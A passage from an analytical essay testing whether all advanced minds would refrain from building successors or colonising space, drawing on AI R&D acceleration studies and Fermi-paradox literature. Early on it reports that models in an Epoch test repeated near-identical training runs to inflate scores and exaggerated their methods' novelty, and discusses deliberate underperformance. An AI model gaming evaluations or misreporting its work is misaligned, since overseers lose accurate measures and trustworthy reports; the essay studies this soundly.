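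These figures are uncertain. METR's estimates of the pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate was 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration, because Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. But even METR's lowest estimate is an acceleration, and a reluctant workforce would have slowed the work down.

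Anthropic similarly told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

### Can they do the research alone?

Current models still seem unable to carry out the whole process. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places none of the models at its High threshold for AI self-improvement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account of two case studies, points out that most successes have come on tasks whose results are easy to check.

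*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more demanding test by the research group Epoch AI. Researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training technique. They gave each model 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and compared the results with a recent human-invented technique that neither had seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

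Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gains by a generous measure, but only 15% after the researchers allowed for its slower training. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably knew the human technique from their training data but still fell short of its gains. So the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying one out.

A model that wanted to avoid being surpassed might fail on purpose, but Sol and Fable 5 showed little sign of that. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make their methods look better, and their records show they knew this would inflate the scores. Their reports then exaggerated how new the methods were. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was intentional cheating, but it looks much more like an attempt to pass the test than reluctance to build a better model.

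The abilities have so far emerged in roughly the order Salib expected. In 2024 he found that GPT-4 could explain why a more capable AI might threaten a less capable one, but was not very good at machine learning research. Its successors are much better at research, though they have not mastered all of it. They can presumably explain the danger at least as well as GPT-4 could, yet they help build more capable models, so being able to explain a risk is evidently not enough to make a system avoid it.

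### Why this is a weak test

Salib predicted what would happen if AIs could decide for themselves, but so far companies decide which models to build. Companies also train their systems to follow instructions, and would probably soon retrain one that refused to help with AI research. A system's cooperation is therefore little evidence of what it would do if it could choose freely.

A present model may also have no lasting goal for a successor to threaten. Even if it has one, a particular task may not threaten that goal. Luna was smaller than Sol, so it posed no obvious threat to any goal Sol might have had. A model that finds a slightly better training technique may contribute very little to the system that eventually replaces it.

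A better experiment would give a model a lasting goal and control over some computing power, which it could use to pursue the goal directly, study alignment or train a more capable successor. Researchers would vary the chance that the successor kept the goal, how well the model was already achieving it, and whether the model expected to be replaced. If Salib is right, the model should choose not to train a successor when the successor is unlikely to keep the goal and the model has a lot to lose. Researchers would need to observe what the model did as well as ask it, because its training data probably includes many essays about the dangers of AI and it could repeat what they recommend.

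The record therefore doesn't refute Salib, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that all advanced minds would stop. They would all stop if the chance of aligning a successor stayed below the level at which even the agent with the least to lose would build one, and if rivals gave no agent a reason to hurry. The claim is wrong if even one agent learns to align a successor with itself, or has so little to lose that it builds one without knowing how to align it.

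## Second case: a shared reason not to colonise space

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of other civilisations if advanced ones are common and some are much older than ours. One kind of answer is that advanced minds could settle other stars but have good reason not to. Most of the reasons for restraint discussed here come from answers of this kind.

One of these reasons would keep every advanced mind from colonising space only if it applied whatever the mind wanted and outweighed what the mind could gain from even the safest probe it could design. These conditions are hard to meet because the reason to expand is unusually strong.

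### One probe is enough to begin

A von Neumann probe is a self-copying spacecraft that could spread from star to star without further help. Since one successful launch could begin settling much of the observable universe, Bostrom thinks expansion may be worthwhile even if each new star adds very little.

Even an agent that cares only about its home planet could use distant matter for defence and to build computers that work out how to use the planet better. Each improvement would help less than the one before, but materials would also keep getting easier to obtain, so Bostrom thinks the process might continue indefinitely. The machinery would spread outward in a sphere at some fraction of the speed of light until the expansion of the universe had carried everything else out of reach.

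Impatience wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from colonising space. An agent that cares less about later benefits also cares less about the resources it will spend later, so a probe that it could launch in 100 million years may still be worth launching then. But the agent has to spend resources on a probe long before it can use what the probe finds, so a very impatient agent might never launch one. If the trip takes 1,000 years and the agent discounts the future by 1% a year, matter at the destination is worth about 1/21,000 as much to it as the same matter at home.

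For patient agents, colonising space seems to take few resources. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly the energy of the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre near the Earth in nine hours. Slowing down at the destination would take additional energy. At that speed, probes could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, a thousandth of its age.

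Ivliev was replying to Sergey Popov. Earlier in 2026, Popov argued that civilisations will let AI make more of their largest decisions, and that a rational AI would reject a galactic empire if the main motives for it were prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees about flags and crewed expeditions, but argues that a rational AI might still want backups, archives and a closer look at living planets, because "rationality is goal-relative".

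The case for backups comes down to a condition:

*pV* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that a catastrophe destroys everything at home within a billion years, *V* is the value the agent places on its survival and heritage, and *c* is the cost of the probes. Since *c* is tiny, Ivliev concludes that almost any agent with something to lose should send probes.

This ignores the harm that the probes might do. If *r* is the chance that they create a threat, and *L* is what the agent would then lose, the condition becomes

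*pV* > *c* + *rL*

Suppose *p* is 1%, *r* is 2%, and the agent would lose everything in either case. If it wants only to survive, it should stay home even if the probes are free. Cheap probes are therefore not enough to settle whether an agent should colonise space, and several of the arguments for restraint are arguments that *rL* is large.

Bostrom also cautions that an agent that doesn't know whether powerful rivals exist has to consider how they would react, which complicates its reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

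### The proposed reasons for restraint

Each proposed reason combines a belief with a goal. Agents that share the belief but not the goal can ignore the reason.

| Proposed reason | Belief it needs | Goal it also needs | A goal for which it fails | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonies would drift away and become rivals | Colonies will come to want other things and will be able to attack | To keep something a rival could take | That life of any kind spreads | Waiting, or sending limited probes |
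| Hidden civilisations would attack | Expanding makes destruction more likely | To survive | That others learn it once existed | Expanding quietly, or staying home |
| Computing will be cheaper in a colder universe | Energy will buy far more computation later | To do as much computing as possible in total | To finish one calculation soon | Expanding now and using the resources later |
| Extra resources add little | The benefit of resources levels off | One that modest resources nearly satisfy | As many decimals of pi as possible | Expanding only a little |
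| Fast growth cannot last | Rapid expansion ends in collapse | To last a long time | To become as large as possible, however briefly | Expanding slowly |
| Turning inward is better | Dense computers near home do more than distant ones | One that computing at home can satisfy | To study other planets up close | Staying home, perhaps with backups elsewhere |
| Whoever runs our simulation would end it | We live in a simulation, and expansion makes its end more likely | That the simulated world continues | To affect only the world outside | Staying home |
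| Older powers would punish expansion | They are watching and can enforce a ban | To keep something they could take | To reach one other star at any price | Whatever they permit |
| Older powers have norms we should respect | The norms exist, and we can discover them | To do what the norms require | Any goal that gives the norms no weight | Whatever the norms require |

### Would fixed goals keep colonies loyal?

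An order sent to a colony a hundred light years away would take a century to arrive. In that time, the colony could become as powerful as its maker and develop different goals. Ivliev cites Carl Sagan and William Newman's warning that uncontrolled self-copying probes could infect the galaxy, so advanced civilisations might avoid building them.

In *Where are the aliens?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, said that all humans are now within a seventh of a second of each other, but their descendants will eventually be too far apart to coordinate. He suggested that we might want to decide in advance on some things that should be true for all of them. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, think that decisions made before launch could last even after colonies lose contact, especially if the decisions partly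 enforce themselves.

One way to do this would be to give every probe a fixed goal and have it pass on an exact copy. The copying is probably the easy part, because a probe can check a copy before switching it on. A 128-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, would miss a random error only about once in 3 × 10³⁸ cases. Ivliev estimates that slowly multiplying probes could number up to a billion within a few million years. If copies went unchecked and each probe had a one-in-a-million chance of receiving an altered goal, up to about a thousand would have one.

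Exact copies can still be rivals if their goal is agent-relative, such as "that I control this galaxy". To prevent this, the maker has to give its probes an agent-neutral goal, or one that refers to the maker rather than to whichever probe holds it. Even then, a distant colony might act against its maker because it had different evidence about how to achieve their shared goal.

Keeping the wording of a goal fixed also doesn't settle how to apply it. Two probes meant to protect living things might find chemistry that their maker never imagined and disagree about whether it is alive. Bostrom notes that an agent may have to restate its goal when its basic picture of the world changes. A probe might also change its goal deliberately to make a deal with a stronger civilisation.

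The maker's goals may change instead. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a civilisation may be unsure of its values when it launches and unable to renegotiate the plan afterwards, so it may want to leave room for other views. Suppose Alice sends out probes to fill the galaxy with computers and later wishes she had left it alone. Her probes would now be her rivals because they would still be pursuing her old goal.

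All this assumes that the maker can give the probe the goal it intends. A maker that can't align a successor can't be sure of aligning a colony that may grow into one. Such a maker could send something simpler, such as a telescope that never copies itself. Ivliev suggests limits on copying, regular checks and a way to shut probes down. A shutdown order could travel no faster than light, so a limit built into the probe would be safer. If each probe made three copies and copying stopped after ten generations, the last generation would contain about 59,000 probes.

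Fixed goals therefore remove most of the risk of creating rivals for a maker that can align its probes, has a goal that doesn't turn copies into competitors, and won't change its mind. Other makers have a reason to wait or to send machines too limited to become rivals. An agent that only wants life to spread has much less to worry about, since a rebellious colony would still contain life.

### Attack by hidden civilisations

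The dark forest theory, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, starts from two axioms that *Broadcasting in the Dark Forest* (2016) quotes: life's goal is to survive, and matter is finite. Civilisations are so far apart that they communicate too slowly to build trust, so each does best to destroy any developing civilisation before it becomes a threat, and the survivors hide.

The first axiom supplies the shared goal that the argument needs. An agent that valued contact more than survival could accept all the theory's claims about distance and danger and still announce itself. The theory also doesn't favour staying home in every sense, because attacking distant civilisations requires sending something out.

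Even agents that want only to survive may disagree about whether to expand. Suppose an agent that stays at home has a 1% chance of being attacked, and an attack would destroy it. Settling many stars would raise the chance of an attack to 10%. If only one attack in twenty could reach every colony, the chance of total destruction would fall to 0.5%, but if half could, it would rise to 5%. Nobody can observe a civilisation that is hiding successfully, so two agents with different priors might never agree on which figure is closer to the truth.

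In a variant of the theory, somebody has left machines around the galaxy that destroy newcomers. *Hunters in the dark*, a conference poster by Sandberg and Armstrong (2013), is a game-theoretic analysis of these probes. Sandberg and colleagues cite the poster when they note that the simplest way for an older civilisation to control younger ones could be to prevent them from emerging, but our existence shows that nobody has done that here.

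Sandberg and colleagues also consider what would happen if two fully developed civilisations met while expanding. They would have nearly equal resources at the point of contact, and could fight, keep a border or, if their goals were compatible, join together. If both wanted only resources, each could deter an invasion by threatening to destroy what the invader hoped to take.

This threat wouldn't deter civilisations with certain goals. Suppose one civilisation wants above all to prevent suffering, and the other plans to cause a great deal of it. The first would be glad to see the second's resources destroyed, even if it lost heavily itself. So the danger of meeting a rival depends on the rival's goals as well as its strength.

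Defenders may have an advantage, since moving weapons between stars takes a lot of resources and theirs are already in place. But an attacker with a large territory could draw forces from increasingly distant parts of it, and Sandberg and colleagues leave open which effect would be larger. Expansion is less dangerous if defence is usually easier, whereas easier attack gives an agent more reason to hide, but also more reason to keep a copy of itself somewhere else.

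### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues proposed that advanced civilisations might be aestivating, which means sleeping through a period that is too warm. Their argument starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

*T* is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can perform many operations reversibly, which requires no such minimum energy. But it will make some errors, and correcting them eventually requires erasing bits.

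The radiation that fills space is now at about 2.7 kelvin, so one joule is enough to erase about 4 × 10²² bits. As the universe expands, this radiation will cool to a minimum of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in about 1.4 trillion years. At that temperature, one joule would be enough to erase about 4 × 10⁵² bits, or 10³⁰ times as many. The energy in the Earth's mass alone could then power more computation than an agent could get today by using all the energy in the observable universe.

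Sandberg and colleagues expect the gain to be smaller in practice, because a working computer warms itself. A civilisation the size of a galactic supercluster that used just one watt would stay at about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin, far above the minimum temperature. They consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic, since below that temperature quantum effects limit the computer more than heat does. The universe will be that cold in about 270 billion years, and each joule will then allow about 270 million times as much computation as it does now.

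An agent that wanted as much computation as possible would gain from waiting, if it could keep all its parts from starting early. The long delay might not matter to it, because it could switch itself off and not experience it. But an agent that wanted to finish one calculation soon would gain nothing by waiting a trillion years for computation to become more efficient.

Even an agent with the right goal has a reason to expand before it sleeps. A supercluster contains more than 10²² times the mass of the Earth, counting dark matter, and anything the agent doesn't claim may belong to somebody else when it wakes. Under the hypothesis, civilisations therefore spread first, leave machines to guard their territory and then wait. Sandberg and colleagues say that some civilisations with limited goals might be content to wait at home, but that this is risky because others may expand.

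Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the reason for waiting. Landauer's formula gives the energy needed to erase a bit when the waste heat goes into the radiation that fills space. But a civilisation can put that heat elsewhere, because the present universe is full of other things that can absorb it.

Imagine a hot block and a cold block with an engine between them. Heat flows through the engine, which uses some of the energy to erase bits and passes the waste heat to the cold block. This can continue until the blocks reach the same temperature. If *S* is their combined entropy at the start and *S*ₘₐₓ is their entropy at the end, the largest number of bits the engine can erase is

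(*S*ₘₐₓ − *S*) ÷ (*k* ln 2)

The temperature of space doesn't appear in this formula, so waiting for space to cool wouldn't increase the number of erasures. The agent uses up the difference between the blocks, and that difference allows as many erasures today as it would in a trillion years.

Waiting would pay only after the agent had used up all such differences. Suppose its matter is then at a temperature of 100 units, while space is at 10 units and will fall to 1. Bennett and colleagues show that the number of bits it can erase by letting its matter cool is proportional to

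*R* − 1 − ln *R*

where *R* is the temperature of the matter divided by the temperature of space. Starting at once, when *R* is 10, gives 6.7. Waiting until *R* is 100 gives 94.4, about fourteen times as much. An agent that started at once and then used each tiny further drop in temperature as it came would gain almost nothing extra.

Even at that stage, the agent could enclose some of the radiation in a huge container and use it as another block instead of waiting. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has no reason to wait before it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up. Until then, the cooling of space gives it another reason to take control of more matter, including matter that would otherwise be useless.

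The objection assumes an agent with nearly perfect engineering. An agent that had to release its waste heat into space would still gain by waiting. Bennett and colleagues also say their model leaves out features of the real universe that might undermine both arguments, such as the limited amount of radiation within reach. But the dispute is about when to use resources, and on either view an agent that wanted as much computation as possible would start collecting them early.

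### When more resources stop helping

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2026) argues that advanced AIs may have no incentive to colonise whole galaxies. Vallstrom says that returns diminish when the benefit grows more slowly than every root of the resources used (square root, cube root and so on), as a logarithm does. With a logarithmic benefit, going from one star to ten helps as much as going from ten billion to a hundred billion.

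Human life satisfaction seems to rise with the logarithm of income, and many rich countries are past the point where using more resources adds much to well-being. Backup colonies also bring diminishing returns. If each colony has an independent 90% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 99% with two colonies and 99.9% with three. An agent that wanted only a safe backup might stop after a few.

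But diminishing returns alone don't make expansion a mistake. Suppose a probe uses a millionth of a star's resources and brings in one more star. An agent whose benefit grows logarithmically with its resources is better off after sending it, no matter how many stars it already has. An extra star is worth less to an agent that has many, but so are the resources used to send the probe.

Agents therefore have a reason for restraint only if colonising space has a downside that doesn't shrink along with the benefit. One possible downside is risk. An agent that is already nearly satisfied has little to gain and a lot to lose, like the one that wanted a garden to survive. Vallstrom suggests another, harm to others. Evolution often favours cooperation, because a hunter who shares a large catch may receive food on a bad day. Cooperative AIs would want a good reason before doing anything as disruptive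 as taking over a galaxy.

This argument may well hold for AIs that evolve among others of similar strength. It is less convincing for a singleton, which has no neighbours whose help it needs. The evidence about income and well-being also comes from humans, and an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible may value the billionth star nearly as much as the first.

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) suggests that rapid expansion may end in collapse. Its example is Easter Island, where the loss of natural resources probably contributed to a steep fall in population. Growth in space is also limited because a population growing at a steady rate eventually outgrows the volume it can reach. A population that grows by 1% a year becomes about 21,000 times larger every 1,000 years, but if its frontier moves at a constant speed, the volume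 it has reached grows only eightfold between year 1,000 and year 2,000.

These limits apply to the speed of expansion, and a civilisation that understood them could grow more slowly. Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that it could still colonise space or explore with small, long-lived probes. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) adds that the limits can't explain the absence of aliens if they affect only some civilisations, and only before those civilisations start to colonise other stars.

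John Smart has proposed that advanced civilisations turn inward, towards ever smaller and denser computers. Light takes years to travel between stars, so an agent that had to keep all its parts in close contact would have a reason to stay compact. Sandberg and colleagues note that this reason depends on the agent's goal. Very distant colonies add little if knowledge is valuable only when the whole civilisation shares it, but they can be worth as much as near ones if happiness or beauty matters wherever it occurs.

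An inward-looking civilisation would also remain vulnerable to a disaster at home. Ivliev replies to Smart that such a civilisation could spend nearly everything on local computing and still send a few backups. Refusing to send any would make sense only if a disaster were impossible, if the civilisation didn't care about its long-term future, or if the backups themselves were dangerous enough, which the term *rL* accounts for.

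### Simulators, watchers and older powers

The remaining reasons assume that somebody more powerful exists. If we live in a simulation, whoever runs it might switch it off when an AI begins to expand, perhaps because a larger civilisation takes more computing power to simulate. Bostrom says that the possibility of a simulation could give superintelligent agents shared instrumental reasons, but that these would depend on the kind of simulation they thought they were in.

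Suppose an agent gives a probability *s* to being in a simulation. Let *x* be the chance that the simulators end it if the agent expands, and *h* the chance that they end it if the agent stays home. Expansion adds

*s* × (*x* − *h*)

to the chance of being switched off. A high value of *s* isn't enough to make this positive. Simulators who wanted to study expansion might switch off the worlds in which nothing happened, and then *h* would be larger than *x*. An agent with no idea what the simulators want has no reason to think that staying home is safer.

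The agent also has to care about the simulated world. An agent that wanted paperclips only in the world outside could make none from inside a simulation. It should plan as if it isn't in one, because its choice makes a difference only in that case.

Watchers inside our own universe would be easier to reason about. The sleeping civilisations in the aestivation hypothesis might leave machines to enforce a ban on younger civilisations launching self-copying probes. Wiblin and Harris explain that we might not notice these machines until we broke their rules, and that breaking them "might be our last action as a species". Nearly any agent with plans for the future would have a reason to obey the ban if it believed that the watchers existed and could enforce it. But the ban might permit a telescope, and an agent that doubted the ban could test it with something that used few resources and was hard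 to trace.

Fear of punishment is only one reason an agent might defer to older powers. Bostrom's draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* recommends humility towards such powers and their norms. It uses "cosmic host" for any being or group of beings whose preferences prevail on the largest scale. The host might include civilisations elsewhere in a very large universe, the people running a simulation or the supernatural beings of religious traditions.

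For the host's norms to keep every advanced mind at home, at least five things would have to be true:

1. The host exists, and its members agree closely enough to have norms.
2. The norms apply to places that the host doesn't control directly.
3. A young superintelligence could find out what they are.
4. They forbid colonising space.
5. Every advanced mind would have a strong enough reason to obey.

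The draft is mostly about how humans should build AI, and it doesn't establish the fourth point. A host might want newcomers to leave room for others, or to settle regions it can't reach. Bostrom also allows that the host's members might have conflicting aims, in which case there may be no common rule about expansion to obey.

The fifth point requires a motive to comply. If the host can reward or punish, most agents have a practical reason to obey, though a power thousands of light years away would be slow to act. An agent might also comply because it expects similar minds elsewhere to make the same choice, but this motive applies only to agents that reason alike. Norms with moral authority but no enforcement would not stop an agent that doesn't care about morality.

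### Which reasons survive a change of goal?

Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, argues that an advanced civilisation would have self-preservation and resource acquisition as instrumental goals, whatever its ultimate goals. Acquiring resources is a reason to expand. Self-preservation could be a reason to expand or not to, since a colony may be a refuge or a threat.

Reasons that involve a risk of destruction apply to the widest range of goals. A rebellious colony, a hidden attacker, an offended watcher or the end of a simulation could ruin an agent's plans whether it wants to calculate decimals of pi, tend a garden or keep planets untouched. Nearly every agent that needs time to achieve its goal therefore has some reason to avoid triggering these dangers, but how much risk it should accept still depends on what it hopes to gain.

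By contrast, waiting for a colder universe matters mainly to agents that want a lot of computation. Diminishing returns and turning inward matter to agents that can get nearly everything they want close to home. The moral authority of older powers matters only to agents that care about it. The limits to growth apply to almost every agent that expands, but they are a reason to expand more slowly.

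The reason to expand isn't universal either, but it applies to more goals than it first appears to. An agent that wanted other planets to remain untouched would not settle them. It might still send machines into empty space to guard the planets, because staying home would not stop Alice from settling them.

Almost all the reasons that survive are objections to particular kinds of expansion, namely releasing probes that copy themselves without limit, have unpredictable goals or reveal where they came from. They count much less against one small probe that has a fixed task and can't copy itself. The possible exception is the chance of being in a simulation, because the simulators might object to any launch. But no evidence from inside a good simulation would show that they do.

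The claim that all advanced minds will stay home would be true if every possible launch, including the most limited and best hidden, were too risky even for the agent most eager to go. It is false if some agent can design a probe that is safe enough for its own goals. A narrower prediction, that most advanced minds will avoid releasing self-copying probes they can't control, is much more likely to be true.

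## How many exceptions can the claim survive?

A prediction about most advanced minds is enough for some purposes. If we were about to meet an alien civilisation, it would help to know that 99% of such civilisations are careful with self-copying probes. But this wouldn't explain why nobody has settled our galaxy, because one careless or ambitious civilisation could have done so.

To pass the fifth test, the defender of a claim must say how many exceptions would make it fail for its intended purpose, and show that we should expect fewer. Whether the claim passes depends on how many agents could be exceptions and how much one of them could do alone.

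### Fermi's question

Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (Hart, 1975) was the first formal version of the puzzle, according to *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019). Hart estimated that ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that with stops. Anyone who set out more than two million years ago has therefore had time to get here, and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old. No beings from other planets live on Earth now, so Hart concluded that we are probably alone in the galaxy.

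Some people thought aliens could visit Earth but choose not to, perhaps because they prefer spiritual contemplation. Hart replied that this might explain why the inhabitants of one planet stayed home in 600,000 BC, but not why their descendants also stayed home a thousand years later, or why nobody came from any other planet. Even an explanation that worked 90% of the time would fail. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (2014) uses the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake of applying something that might be true of one culture to every culture of every species.

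Someone who believes in convergence can accept all this. Hart rejected such explanations because nobody had shown that they applied to every civilisation at every time, and a reason that every superintelligence had to act on would have no exceptions. His argument doesn't settle whether such a reason exists, but it shows that anyone who claims one does has to prove that it applies in every case.

In 1983 the scientist and novelist David Brin turned Hart's point into a general requirement, which he called non-exclusivity. Lecture notes on his paper, *The 'Great Silence'*, describe non-exclusivity as the assumption that diversity will prevail unless something enforces conformity. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) treats it as a preference for explanations with few independent causes. If one old civilisation destroyed itself in a nuclear war, we would still need a separate explanation for every other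 civilisation. But a gamma-ray burst that caused mass extinctions across much of the galaxy would explain the absence of many civilisations at once.

*The 'great silence'* (Science Frontiers, 1984) reports that Brin found only two explanations that fitted both the observations and this requirement. In one, a hostile civilisation sends out machines that destroy newcomers. In the other, waves of settlers ruin the planets where intelligent life might have evolved. Neither involves an agreement to hold back. If one civilisation in 10,000 were hostile enough to build such machines, it could silence all the others, so a single exception could explain the silence everywhere.

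### Bostrom's five considerations

Billions of planets have produced no civilisation that we can see. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, calls the explanation the Great Filter, meaning one or more very improbable steps between a lifeless planet and a visible civilisation. If the improbable step is in our past, such as the origin of life, there may be hardly anyone else. If it is still ahead of us, nearly every civilisation at our stage fails to spread, perhaps because it destroys itself. A shared reason to stay home would also be a filter ahead of us, though much less frightening than self-destruction.

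Bostrom argues that a disaster could be the Great Filter only if it destroyed virtually every advanced civilisation. Asteroids wouldn't be reliable enough, because some civilisations would escape them by luck. A dangerous technology might be reliable enough if every civilisation eventually discovered it and it almost always destroyed them. A shared reason for restraint would have to be just as reliable, but unlike a dangerous technology, it would work only on agents with certain goals.

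Bostrom gives five considerations against the idea that everyone stays home:

1. Life on Earth spreads wherever it can survive.
2. Humans have spread across the whole planet, and keep a space station at vast expense.
3. Most resources are in space, and a civilisation could use them for whatever it values.
4. A civilisation that doesn't want to expand may change its mind after a hundred years, or fifty thousand.
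5. If even one civilisation expands, it makes no difference that the others didn't.

The first two are evidence about evolved creatures, and may be weak evidence about designed minds. The third is a reason that some goals would outweigh. The last two are harder to answer because they don't depend on what a typical civilisation wants. Bostrom estimates that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years. On that timescale, a delay of fifty thousand years would hardly matter.

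Changes of mind are a serious problem for the claim, even if a civilisation is very stable. Suppose it reconsiders once every 10,000 years and has a 99.99% chance of deciding to stay home each time. Over 100 million years it makes 10,000 such decisions, and the chance that it stays home throughout is only 37%.

### Six hours of energy

Other galaxies add to the number of possible exceptions. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilisation not far beyond ours could send probes to every galaxy within reach. In one version of their plan, it would:

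1. Take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The first collectors would power the mining of material for more, so the whole job would take about 31 years.
2. Launch two probes at each of 760 million galaxies, at 80% of the speed of light. A probe would weigh 15 tonnes, nearly all of it a rocket for slowing down, and would carry a 30-gram machine that could copy itself.
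3. Have each machine build new collectors when it arrived, and launch probes at the stars of its new galaxy.

The launches to other galaxies would use about six hours of the collectors' output. If the self-copying machines weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would use about 11,400 years of output, which is still very little on a cosmic scale. Armstrong and Sandberg think their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust between galaxies are the most vulnerable. Ten times as much large-particle dust would make it hard to get beyond the nearest galaxies.

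They then ran the calculation backwards to find how many galaxies are close enough for probes to have reached us by now.

| Launch date | At 50% of light speed | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago | 263,000 | 1.03 million | 1.89 million |
| 2 billion years ago | 2.57 million | 9.63 million | 16.7 million |
| 5 billion years ago | 76.9 million | 245 million | 388 million |

Many planets are billions of years older than the Earth, so the early launch dates are plausible. An explanation of why nobody is here may therefore have to cover millions of galaxies as well as our own.

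It may also have to cover every group within each civilisation. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that some humans would already like to start settling space, including total utilitarians, space enthusiasts and some religious groups. Others might want to escape a government they hated. As a civilisation's energy supply grows, smaller and smaller groups have enough energy for a launch. A group with one ten-thousandth of the collectors would need about seven years to save up what all the collectors produce in six hours.

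A dominant group might try to stop anyone from leaving. Armstrong and Sandberg think the best way would be to reach the other galaxies first, with probes that acted as police. Even a government that opposed expansion might therefore have to expand. Persuading the first settlers to be restrained might not be enough either. Brin notes in *Xenology* that they couldn't force their restraint on people who travelled on to found new colonies, and that selfish groups would probably expand faster.

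This argument is weaker against a superintelligent singleton, which might have no factions. Armstrong and Sandberg also accept that if a civilisation sends its probes straight to their destinations, there are few generations of colonies in which goals could drift. One civilisation might therefore stay united. Agreement among all civilisations that had never been in contact is much harder to explain, and Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that it may stretch belief.

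### A thousand civilisations

Suppose 1,000 civilisations are able to expand, and each refrains with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refrain is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. If *q* is the probability that each one refrains, an even chance that they all do requires

*q*¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.5, so *q* ≈ 0.9993

The required reliability rises with the number of civilisations, as it did with the number of players in the stag hunt.

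| Number of civilisations | Chance that all refrain if each is 99% likely to | What each needs for an even chance that all refrain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 93.3% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.93% |
| 1,000,000 | Effectively zero | 99.99993% |

A strong tendency to stay home could explain why nobody has come if there are only ten civilisations, but no ordinary tendency would be strong enough if there are a million. Robin Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* gives our own descendants at least a one in a thousand chance of starting to colonise the universe within a million years. If 1,000 civilisations each independently had exactly that chance, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would do it.

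These calculations assume the choices are independent, but a reason that bound every mind would make all the civilisations refrain together. Suppose there is a 99% chance that such a reason exists, and suppose every civilisation expands if it doesn't. Any particular civilisation is still 99% likely to refrain, but the chance that all 1,000 refrain is now also 99%.

Studying a single civilisation wouldn't show whether all civilisations refrain for the same reason or each decides independently. The claim requires their motivations to converge, so knowing how often civilisations refrain isn't enough to support it. One confirmed exception would show that no reason binds every mind, but it wouldn't surprise anyone who thought each civilisation decided independently.

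### What does the silence support?

It is tempting to reason backwards. We see no sign of anyone, so perhaps every advanced mind has found a reason to stay home. To check this, we can compare three hypotheses. Suppose that before looking at the sky we give them these probabilities:

- Civilisations are extremely rare: 0.50
- They are common, and a universal reason keeps them all at home: 0.01
- They are common, and there is no such reason: 0.49

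Silence is certain under the first two hypotheses and, let us say, almost impossible under the third. Seeing no one therefore rules out the third and leaves the odds between the others at 50 to 1. The probability of a universal reason becomes

0.01 ÷ (0.50 + 0.01) ≈ 0.02

So the silence doubles the probability, but only to about 2%. Nearly all the remaining probability is on the hypothesis that civilisations are rare. The result depends heavily on the priors.

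| Prior that civilisations are rare | Prior for a universal reason | Probability of a universal reason after the silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 17% |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |

Silence is strong evidence for a universal reason only if we were already nearly sure that civilisations are common. Carl Sagan may have been almost that sure, since Bostrom quotes him as writing about the origin of life that "as soon as conditions permit, up it pops". Even then, the silence could have another explanation that applies to every civilisation, such as a technology that destroys all its discoverers.

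*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that nobody should be so sure that our galaxy contains other civilisations. People often estimate their number by multiplying single best guesses for several factors, such as the share of planets with life. Suppose there are nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, which makes an empty galaxy almost impossible. But if we allow for the whole range of each factor, the chance of an empty galaxy is about 21%, because several factors may be low together.

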